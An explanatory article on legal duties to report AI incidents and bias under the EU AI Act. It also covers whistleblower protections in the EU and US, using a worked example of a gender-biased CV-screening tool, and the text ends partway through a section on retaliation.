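# Reporting AI Bias and Incidents: Legal Duties and Whistleblower Protection in the EU and US

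## What a duty to report and a whistleblower protection are

In AI law, a duty to report requires an organisation to tell a public authority when one of its AI systems has caused a particular kind of harm. A whistleblower protection forbids an employer from punishing a person who passes on information about wrongdoing or danger learned through work. Both can apply to the same facts. Suppose an analyst notices that the software their company uses to screen job applications rejects women far more often than men. Whether the company must tell a regulator is a separate legal question from whether it may dismiss the analyst for telling one, and the two usually fall under different statutes and go before different bodies.

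Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, the company's obligations depend on whether it makes an AI system or uses one. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own screening tool is both provider and deployer.

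The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what harm triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if no one files it. A regulator enforces the duty, typically by investigating and then ordering changes or imposing a fine. If the law sets no deadline and no consequence, the duty is in practice little more than a recommendation. Complete duties are rare. Of the survey's 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 78 list no provision at all, and the other 27 include recommendations as well as obligations.

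A whistleblower protection requires much less of a company than a duty to report does. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that a bill before the US Congress would place no affirmative obligation on AI companies, which would only have to refrain from retaliating. Some laws also require employers to run a reporting channel. The right belongs to the worker, who normally has to assert it in court or before a labour agency after the retaliation has happened. The US has whistleblower provisions in more than fifty federal statutes, by the count in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the remedies vary widely. Some give the worker only a right to sue, while others add a financial reward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protection is generally stronger for public employees than for private ones,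 which matters because private companies build most of the leading models.

These laws forbid retaliation. The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), defines it as any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and causes, or may cause, unjustified detriment to the person who reported. Dismissal is the obvious form, but the US bill also covers demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. An employer may still dismiss a whistleblower for poor work, provided that the report was not the reason.

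Protection usually requires a reasonable belief, which means the worker must have had good grounds at the time, even if she turns out to be wrong. The preamble to the European Union's directive extends protection to people who raise reasonable suspicions without positive evidence, but not to those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours. The analyst would therefore keep her protection even if an audit later traced the gap between men and women to mislabelled data, as long as the figures she saw gave her good reason for concern.

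### Whether an employee has to report

An ordinary employee generally has no personal legal duty to report an AI incident or a biased system to the authorities. Where a duty exists, it falls on the organisation. The AI Act's incident rules bind providers and deployers, and California's law on the most capable models binds the developer. The EU whistleblower directive is worded as a permission, providing that information on breaches "may be reported" through internal channels. A later article provides that reporting persons "shall report" through set channels, but this governs only how they report once they have decided to do so.

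Some individuals do have a duty to report. The preamble to the EU Whistleblower Directive mentions people whom national or Union law requires to report, for instance because it is part of their job or because the breach is a criminal offence. This may apply to a compliance officer but usually not to a data scientist. The AI Act's definition of a provider also includes natural persons, so a developer who sells a system under her own name has the provider's duties herself. An employment contract may separately require staff to report faults to a manager, but that obligation is between them and the employer.

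### Why each kind of law needs the other

Because regulators rarely see inside a company, a reporting duty relies on the company to disclose facts that may expose it to fines and lawsuits. Bullock and Arnold argue that often only the people who helped create a model will know enough to identify its risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) likewise describes employees as far better placed than outside regulators to detect them. A company's automated monitors also miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If insiders cannot speak safely, a regulator has few ways to learn that a company has not disclosed a reportable incident.

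Whistleblower protection is firmest where the employer has broken a rule. California's general whistleblower statute, for example, covers a worker who reports a violation of any law or regulation but, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, not a worker who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. Some newer laws and bills cover such dangers too. Under statutes like California's, a duty to report incidents can extend protection to more workers. If a company must report an incident within a set number of days, failing to do so is itself a violation, so a worker who discloses that failure is reporting a breach even if the incident broke no other rule.

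### Incidents and patterns

A reporting deadline can run from the date of an incident, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or an AI agent deleting a hospital's records. But systematic bias, a system's repeated tendency to treat one group worse than another, is visible only in aggregate data.

The usual way to find bias in screening software is to compare selection rates. Say that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If women had passed at the men's rate, 90 more of them would have gone through, but nobody can say which 90. Each rejected woman sees only her own rejection,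 which may well have been correct, and no single decision in the log looks like a malfunction.

The ratio is also a rough guide. If the software passes six of ten men, passing five of ten women gives a ratio of 0.83 and passing four gives 0.67, so one applicant determines whether the tool meets the four-fifths threshold. A low ratio also does not settle whether anyone broke the law. The National Law Review describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, separate from the two legal theories it can support. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that federal guidelines on disparate-impact liability in employment are unconstitutional. By August, the federal agency for employment discrimination had proposed to rescind the guidelines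 that contain the four-fifths rule, as Maurer (2026) reported in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*. Experts still advised employers to keep running the analysis.

People outside the company can sometimes detect a pattern too, if somebody collects their complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing a group's share of complaints with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. If a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and 35% of complainants, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Part of that may be because its members are more willing to complain. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many complaints per actual harm as the average applicant, its true rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). In real data on mortgages and vaccines, the method identified groups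 already known to suffer more harm. Its main weakness is that the 1.25 has to come from an assumption or from other research.

Rules built around events fit all this badly. It is hard to say which day a deadline should start when the evidence is a ratio that drifted below 0.8 over several months. Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of recurring failures, and of harms that one model spreads across many people, as an open problem. The EU counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as "serious incidents", so some discrimination qualifies, but the Act's wording still refers to an incident or a malfunction.

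Public databases of AI incidents have the same gap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two that define an incident as a single event, and warned that harms which accumulate over time are unlikely to appear in them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

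Whistleblower protection depends less on dates, because a worker can report a continuing practice as easily as an accident. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known cases from many industries between 1978 and 2020. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of them, and where its end date was known, it had lasted a median of three years. An insider with access to a biased system's aggregate figures may therefore be the person most likely to report the bias, whether or not the company has a duty to do so.

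### Three routes and five questions

A worker who decides to report a problem can go to a manager, a compliance office or an internal hotline. Internal reporting is fast because it reaches the people who can switch the system off, but it also alerts anyone who might want to hide the evidence.

The regulatory route is to report to a public authority. For example, since November 2025 people have been able to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office through the Commission's online tool (Cleary Gottlieb, *Whistleblowing in Focus*, 2026). The AI Office enforces the Act for general-purpose models.

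Public reporting means going to the press, social media or a campaign group, and it has the least legal protection. In the EU, according to Koivula and Koch, the law protects workers who go public only under specific conditions, such as when an earlier report went unanswered or the public is in imminent danger. The US bill would not protect disclosures to the media.

Many whistleblowers use more than one route. In Beri and Baker's sample, half first reported internally, but more than 80% made their last report to an outside party. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation; the range reflects cases with missing information. The sample is a small set of famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary reports lead to retaliation. Still, the figures suggest that retaliation is common enough for a worker to want to know the legal position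 before choosing a route.

A company may have no duty to report on its hiring tool because nothing that happened counts as an incident under the statute, while an analyst who tells a regulator about the tool is fully protected. A law may also require a company to report an event but protect only some of the staff who knew about it. Five questions can be used to compare reporting duties and whistleblower protections.

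| Question | Duty to report | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | The organisation, usually as provider or deployer | The worker, and often contractors and former staff |
| What may or must be reported? | Harms that meet the legal definition must be | Breaches of law may be, and under some statutes serious dangers |
| To whom? | The authority that the law names | Management, an authority or, under conditions, the public |
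| By when? | Within a fixed period, often days | Usually at any time, though a claim over retaliation has a deadline |
| What remedy follows? | An order or a fine against the organisation | Reinstatement, back pay or damages for the worker |

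## The EU duty to report serious incidents, and when bias counts as one

When a high-risk AI system causes a serious incident, Article 73 of the AI Act requires its provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority, each EU member state's regulator for these systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or if it serves as a safety part of certain regulated products listed in Annex I, such as lifts.

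On the best reading of the Act, no provider has to report a serious incident under Article 73 yet. The article's start date has passed, but it has nothing to apply to until the main rules on high-risk systems take effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest. The wording of the duty is already in the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 73* page reproduces it as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

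### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
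- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define most of these terms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that the terms were vague, which made it hard for companies to build a reporting procedure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which went out for consultation in September 2025, proposes that serious harm to health include any condition that puts a person in hospital. Damage to property would be serious if it exceeded 5% of the purchase price and the owner could no longer use the property for its purpose. The loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct would count as irreversible.

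The draft defines "incident or malfunction" broadly. A system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance the provider stated in its technical documentation. Misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy both count.

The system must also have caused the harm. Under the "but for" test in the European Commission's draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. An indirect cause is enough. If software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the software is a cause of the injury even though the doctor made the decision. The same applies when recruitment software discards good candidates because of their gender and the employer looks only at the CVs that pass. This matters for bias because a person usually makes the final decision on a job or a loan, and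 a provider might otherwise argue that the person, rather than the system, caused the harm.

The draft covers harm from using a system for its intended purpose or from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen, but not harm from users' own unexpected errors.

### Deadlines and the first report

A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. Article 73 also sets maximum time limits, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

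| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A person's death | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| A "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states | 2 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

These are maximum periods, and the provider must take the severity of the incident into account. A provider that has established the cause of an injury on day three cannot wait until day fifteen. After a death, the provider must report immediately once it suspects that the system caused it. Somewhat oddly, a company may have to report cross-border discrimination eight days sooner than a death.

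Because two days leaves little time to investigate, the European Commission's text allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The draft guidance recommends this when a provider does not yet know whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible, and the same reasoning applies to any doubtful case with a short deadline.

### The investigation and the authority's response

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the European Commission's draft, the changes to consider include software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files.

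This rule can make it harder to fix a biased system quickly. An engineer who finds that a model marks women down will want to retrain it immediately, because every day of delay means more unfair rejections. But retraining may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The provider can keep a copy of the old model and its logs, switch the tool off, or tell the authorities what it plans to change before making the repair. Reporting the incident alone does not lift the ban, so a provider that wants to make the repair quickly should describe it in its first report.

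The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. It does so under the EU's general law on product surveillance, which allows it to have a dangerous product withdrawn or recalled. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

When the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that also contains the postponement, clarified that these bodies can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could, for example, obtain a hiring tool's test results this way.

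### What deployers must do

The employer or hospital that uses a system will often notice a problem before the provider does. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's draft would interpret "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the draft, a provider that has not answered within 24 hours would count as unreachable.

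Article 26(5) also applies before a serious incident occurs. A deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. An employer that sees a worrying gap between its selection rates for men and women may therefore have to act before it has determined whether a serious incident has occurred.

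### When the report goes to the AI Office

Some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The first group has exceptions, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems that financial institutions or police forces provide. Hiring is not an exception. A company that sells a CV-screening tool built on a language model it trained itself therefore reports a serious incident with that tool to the AI Office, whereas a start-up that builds the same tool on a licensed model reports to the national authorities.

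The deadlines are the same on both routes. In the ordinary case, the report goes to each member state where the incident occurred. On the other route, the AI Office passes the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located, even if nobody was harmed there. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report incidents with the models themselves.

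### When bias counts as a serious incident

Discrimination can fall under the third harm in the definition, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination, and EU directives turn that prohibition into specific obligations, for example on employers.

If a provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent reporting rules in another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only fundamental-rights incidents. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. For example, a bank that provides its own credit-scoring system would report an outage under the EU's financial-sector rules. Under the AI Act, it would report only fundamental-rights incidents, such as a model systematically rejecting applicants from minority neighbourhoods because it uses their postcodes.

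It is unclear how severe a breach of fundamental rights must be to count as a serious incident. Under the Act, harm to health, property or the environment must be "serious", and disruption of infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible". For fundamental rights, the Act requires only an infringement. Read literally, the Act could make a single unlawful rejection by a hiring tool a serious incident.

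The European Commission rejects that reading in its draft, which would limit the duty to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular backgrounds. The draft sets no minimum number of victims or minimum gap between groups.

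The Commission mainly argues that Article 73 concerns serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports that require no action. The rest of the article lends this some support, since each notification starts a seven-day period for the authority and requires a further notification to the Commission. Data protection is also a fundamental right in the EU, so on the literal reading a trivial privacy breach by a high-risk system might trigger the whole procedure, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

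The wording still counts against the Commission. "Serious incident" is a defined term, so its scope would normally come from the definition. Death appears in the same list without the word "serious", presumably because every death is serious, and the legislators may have thought the same about breaches of fundamental rights. The draft also ties its narrow reading to the phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights", but that phrase describes which laws count and has no obvious bearing on how many people a breach must affect.

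The Commission wants to follow the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, where possible. The OECD counts a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights as an "AI incident", but requires a "serious breach" for a "serious AI incident". The AI Act's wording on rights is closer to the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident. Reading "serious" into the Act would bring it into line with the OECD's higher category, which gives the Commission a reasonable argument for requiring that a breach be grave. The OECD's definitions give much less support to the requirement of large scale, because a breach can be grave even if it has only one victim, such as a man who spends a month in prison after a biometric system wrongly identifies him.

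The draft is also inconsistent on this point. One of its examples of indirect causation is a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, after which the lender refuses the loan. If that is a reportable incident, the harm is almost certainly a breach of the person's rights, and nothing in the example suggests a large scale. The European Commission's first stated aim for the duty is to help authorities spot harmful patterns early, and a provider that waits until the harm is large-scale will warn them late.

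On balance, it is defensible to limit the reporting duty to discrimination that is serious enough, but not to limit it strictly to discrimination on a large scale. A provider that relies on the draft guidance and does not report a small but clear case of discrimination is taking a legal risk, because Commission guidance does not bind the courts.

It is unclear how much of the draft guidance will remain in the final version. Article 73 required guidance by 2 August 2025, and the draft came out almost eight weeks late. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November and asked in particular for examples of overlap with other reporting rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But after the July amendment, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka,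 still listed the guidance as a draft, and the Commission appears not to have issued a final version since.

### A worked example: the hiring tool

Suppose a company in Ireland sells a tool that screens job applications. Employers in Germany, France and Spain use it. The company first put the tool on the market in January 2028 and did not develop the underlying model. On Wednesday 1 March 2028, one of the company's data scientists finds that, among equally qualified applicants, the tool has passed 1,000 of 5,000 men and 600 of 5,000 women.

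The tool selects 20% of men and 12% of women, so women pass at 60% of the men's rate. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 400 more of them would have gone through. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this 8-point gap. If the tool treated both groups alike, random variation in groups of this size would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 percentage points, roughly one-eleventh of the actual gap.

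Individual employers could easily have missed the disparity. An employer with 30 male and 30 female applicants would expect six men and three or four women to pass, a difference too small to stand out.

A screening tool that prefers men to equally qualified women is high-risk because hiring is on the Annex III list. It also malfunctions in the draft's sense because it is not performing as intended. To be reportable, the incident must also involve a breach of EU law that protects a fundamental right. The EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work prohibits indirect discrimination (the European counterpart of disparate impact) in recruitment, unless the employer has an objective justification. Because the women are equally qualified, the employer can't rely on the most obvious justification.

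That directive binds the employers, who may not have known what the tool was doing. But under Article 3(49), it is enough that the malfunction led, directly or indirectly, to the breach, even if the provider itself broke no law. The employers considered only the candidates the tool had passed, as in the Commission's recruitment example.

The incident is also reportable under the draft's stricter test, because the tool put 5,000 applicants in three countries at a substantial disadvantage, even though it did not exclude women altogether. If the data scientist had found just one woman whom the tool rejected because of a maternity-leave gap in her CV, the provider would probably have to report that case under the Act's wording but would not have to under the draft.

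**Is it a widespread infringement?** The answer decides whether the company has two days or fifteen. In the text of Article 3(61) that the European Commission publishes, a widespread infringement is an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals' interests and has effects in several countries. There are two descriptions of those effects:

- *Harm abroad.* The conduct harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or took place, where the provider is located, or where the deployer is established if the deployer committed the infringement.
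- *The same conduct in three countries.* One operator commits infringements with common features in at least three member states at the same time, to the detriment of people's collective interests.

Only a semicolon stands between the two descriptions, so it is not clear whether an infringement must match one or both.

The European Commission's draft defines a collective interest as one that a group of people shares. Its examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. It does not list fair access to jobs, but women who apply for work plainly share an interest in it.

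It is harder to determine who committed the infringement. Suppose first that the provider did. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. If the Irish company neglected those checks, it broke EU law by an omission that originated in Ireland and harmed people in three other member states. One operator's failure also had the same effect in Germany, France and Spain at the same time, so the case would match both descriptions. The company might object that the screening "took place" in the three countries where the employers used the tool, which would leave no other country to count under the first description, but the case would still match the second.

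Now suppose the company ran every check the Act requires and still missed the bias. The only infringements are then the employers' breaches of equal-treatment law. The case would probably match neither description, because a German employer has mainly harmed applicants in Germany and three separate employers are not "the same operator".

A gap this large, less than three months after launch, suggests that the company's bias checks were inadequate, so this is probably a widespread infringement, with the report due on Friday 3 March 2028. If later evidence shows that the company did everything required of it, the 15-day limit would have applied, and the last day would have been Thursday 16 March. The company won't know which deadline applies until after 3 March, so it should file an incomplete report by that date, giving the selection rates and the countries affected, and complete it later.

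The company might argue that it was not "aware" of anything on 1 March, because only one employee had seen the figures and no lawyer had assessed them. The Act does not settle whose knowledge counts, but an authority is unlikely to be sympathetic to an argument that rewards slow internal communication. The company would have a stronger argument that, even if it knew its selection rates precisely, it was still unsure whether they showed an infringement of equal-treatment law. The Act's lower standard of "reasonable likelihood" applies to the causal link between the system and the incident, and the Act has no matching standard for doubts about whether anyone has broken that law.

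The report goes to the authorities in Germany, France and Spain, where the incident occurred, not the one in Ireland. If the company cannot tell where an applicant was affected, it would use the employer's business location under the draft. Each authority must then inform its national equality bodies. If the data scientist contacts a regulator herself, EU whistleblower law governs her protection.

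### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general date for its rules to apply. By 2025, the technical standards that providers need for compliance were behind schedule, as were many national authorities. The European Parliament and Council therefore postponed the central obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

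The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, apart from one provision on guidelines. Those sections set out which systems are high-risk, the technical requirements for them, and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 26(5) is in Section 3, so the deployer's duty to pass on incidents has moved to the new dates. But Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 113, under which anything outside the listed exceptions applies from 2 August 2026. Taken alone, that text would mean that providers have had to report serious incidents since that date.

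That conclusion conflicts with two other provisions. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk AI systems", but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not yet apply. Until they do, no system is legally high-risk.

Article 111(2) is a more direct obstacle. If a high-risk system is on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", the Regulation applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. The exemption covers the whole Regulation except its list of prohibited practices, so it includes Article 73. Every hiring tool on sale in December 2026 is on the market before December 2027 and is therefore exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

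The phrase "the date of application of Chapter III" is imprecise because the chapter has several such dates. Section 4, on the bodies that assess high-risk systems, has applied since August 2025. The preamble to the amendment is clearer. It describes the exemption as covering systems already on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, which for high-risk obligations can only mean the new dates in 2027 and 2028.

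Other parts of the amendment fit this reading. It moves machinery to a separate regime and requires the Commission to add requirements equivalent to Article 73 to that regime by 2 August 2028, expressly to keep pace with the high-risk rules. It also gives the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, which is how most incidents would come to light. The European Commission's August 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes the high-risk rules as postponed and makes no exception for incident reports.

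So a provider that discovers a serious incident with a hiring tool in December 2026 has no enforceable duty under Article 73 to report it. It may have duties under other laws, for example if the incident also involves a personal data leak or a fault in a medical device, and it could notify an authority voluntarily. The gap in the drafting makes this somewhat arguable, but an authority that tried to enforce Article 73 today would have to explain which rule makes the system high-risk and why Article 111(2) does not exempt it.

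### Systems already on the market

The exemption in Article 111(2) depends on when the first unit was sold, so it continues to apply after the new rules begin on 2 December 2027. If a company sold the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same type and model to customers years later. The European Parliament and Council confirm in the preamble that later units need no additional certification as long as the design remains unchanged.

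This could reverse the result in the worked example. If the Irish company had launched its tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and not changed its design afterwards, it would have no duty under Article 73 to report anything in March 2028. There would still be 400 missing women, and the employers' liability under equal-treatment law would be the same.

The rule may also discourage providers from correcting bias. If a correction requires a significant change to the design, the tool loses an exemption it would otherwise have kept, and the provider must bear the costs of complying with the Act. Software companies change their products often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years anyway, but providers will have a reason to describe each change as minor.

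Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A tool that screens applicants for a city council will be subject to the duty by that date, while an identical tool made only for private employers could remain exempt.

### The penalty for not reporting

Once the duty applies, the penalty for ignoring it will depend on who supervises the system. Article 99(4) of the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching certain obligations. These include the provider's general obligations in Article 16 and the deployer's obligations in Article 26, but not those in Article 73.

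For systems under national supervision, each member state therefore sets its own penalties for failing to report. The amended Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. These must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. If the Irish company sent no reports to Germany, France and Spain, it could face a different penalty in each country.

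An employer that fails to tell the provider about a serious incident breaches Article 26 and risks a fine listed in the Act itself. A provider that fails to tell the authority may risk less, depending on the country. Article 16 also requires providers to have a quality management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider without such procedures can face the €15 million fine, but one that has them and doesn't follow them faces only national penalties for that failure.

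The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. In the amendment, the European Parliament and Council extended the fines in Article 99(4) to breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed" there. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine for failing to report would be €30 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million. If a company defies a decision ordering it to comply, the AI Office can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the infringement ends if it is a continuing one.

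## Whistleblower protection under EU law

A worker can report a biased AI system whether or not her company has to. In the EU, her protection comes mainly from the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which gives strong rights to people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but the Act's main rules on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Directive does not cover equal-treatment law. Someone who reports a discriminatory hiring tool in December 2026 therefore has to rely mostly on data protection law or on broader national rules.

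### What Article 87 changed

The Directive sets minimum standards that member states had to write into national law by December 2021. A worker who sues her employer normally relies on that national law. Under Article 2 of the Directive, the standards apply to ten areas, including financial services, product safety, consumer protection and data protection, as well as to the EU's finances and internal market. An annex lists the specific laws covered in the ten areas.

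Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, although the EU did not add the Act to that annex. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the July amendment did not change Article 87. The article therefore took effect on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed many of the duties whose breach people might want to report.

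Reports made before that date are less likely to be protected. When the Commission opened its reporting tool in November 2025, it warned that protection for reports about the AI Act would begin only in August 2026, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Protection under the Directive depends on what the worker had grounds to believe when she reported, so a report from March 2026 that concerned only the AI Act probably still has no protection. She could report again now, but her employer might argue that it dismissed her because of the first report.

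### Who has protection

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. Article 4 includes employees, civil servants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, unpaid trainees and the staff of suppliers. It also includes former staff, and applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. A woman rejected by a hiring tool might qualify as an applicant, but she would rarely have the data to show a pattern of bias.

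Colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work have the same protection as the whistleblower, as does a person who helps the whistleblower to report. Koivula and Koch note that the helper must be a natural person, so a support organisation has no protection of its own.

The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it fell within the scope of the Directive. She can therefore qualify for protection even if she was reasonably mistaken about the facts or the law. Article 6 sets no condition about her motives.

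A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the object or purpose of a rule without violating its wording. A worker can also report an attempt to conceal a breach, or a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. The breach may be at another organisation she deals with through her work. This matters for AI because a provider's engineers can often see that a customer is using a system unlawfully.

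### Reporting to the company or to an authority

Every organisation with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. A small AI start-up may not need one, unless national law requires it or certain financial rules apply to the firm. The organisation must keep the worker's identity confidential and acknowledge her report within seven days. An impartial person or department must then follow up on the report and give her feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

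Three months is far longer than the AI Act allows for reporting a serious incident. A company that has to notify a regulator within two or fifteen days can't wait for its internal inquiry to finish, because the worker's report may already have made it aware of the incident. The person running the reporting channel has to pass on the substance of the report quickly without revealing the worker's identity, which may be difficult if only two people had access to the figures.

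The worker can also go straight to an authority. Member states must encourage workers to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but the worker decides where to report. The authority has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If it has no power over the matter, it must forward the report to the authority that does and tell the worker. Forwarding is useful under the AI Act, which divides supervision between the AI Office and many national regulators. An authority may close a clearly minor case, but the worker keeps her protection.

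Each member state decides whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports. A worker who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected.

### Going public

The Directive protects public disclosure, for example to a newspaper, if the worker meets one of these conditions:

- She first reported to an authority, with or without an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
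- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would put her at risk of retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

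A worker who has reported only to her employer does not meet the first condition, no matter how long the company ignores her. Koivula and Koch describe this condition more loosely, as an unanswered report made "internally or externally". A worker who relied on their summary could lose her protection.

Whether discrimination can be a "manifest danger to the public interest" is unclear. An AI system that wrongly turns patients away from emergency care would surely qualify. A biased hiring tool does lasting damage to careers, and its selection rates may make the harm obvious, but the Directive's examples suggest a more urgent kind of danger. The safer course is to report to an authority and wait the three or six months before going public.

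These conditions do not apply where a country has its own system for protecting people who speak directly to the press. Koivula and Koch write that member states have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently, and that many treat public disclosure as a last resort.

### Retaliation, trade secrets and contracts

Article 19 of the EU Whistleblower Directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation. Some are easy to disguise as ordinary management, such as giving a poor reference, withholding training or not renewing a temporary contract. Others include psychiatric referrals and industry blacklisting, which would be particularly damaging in a field with few large employers. Threats and unsuccessful attempts also count as retaliation.

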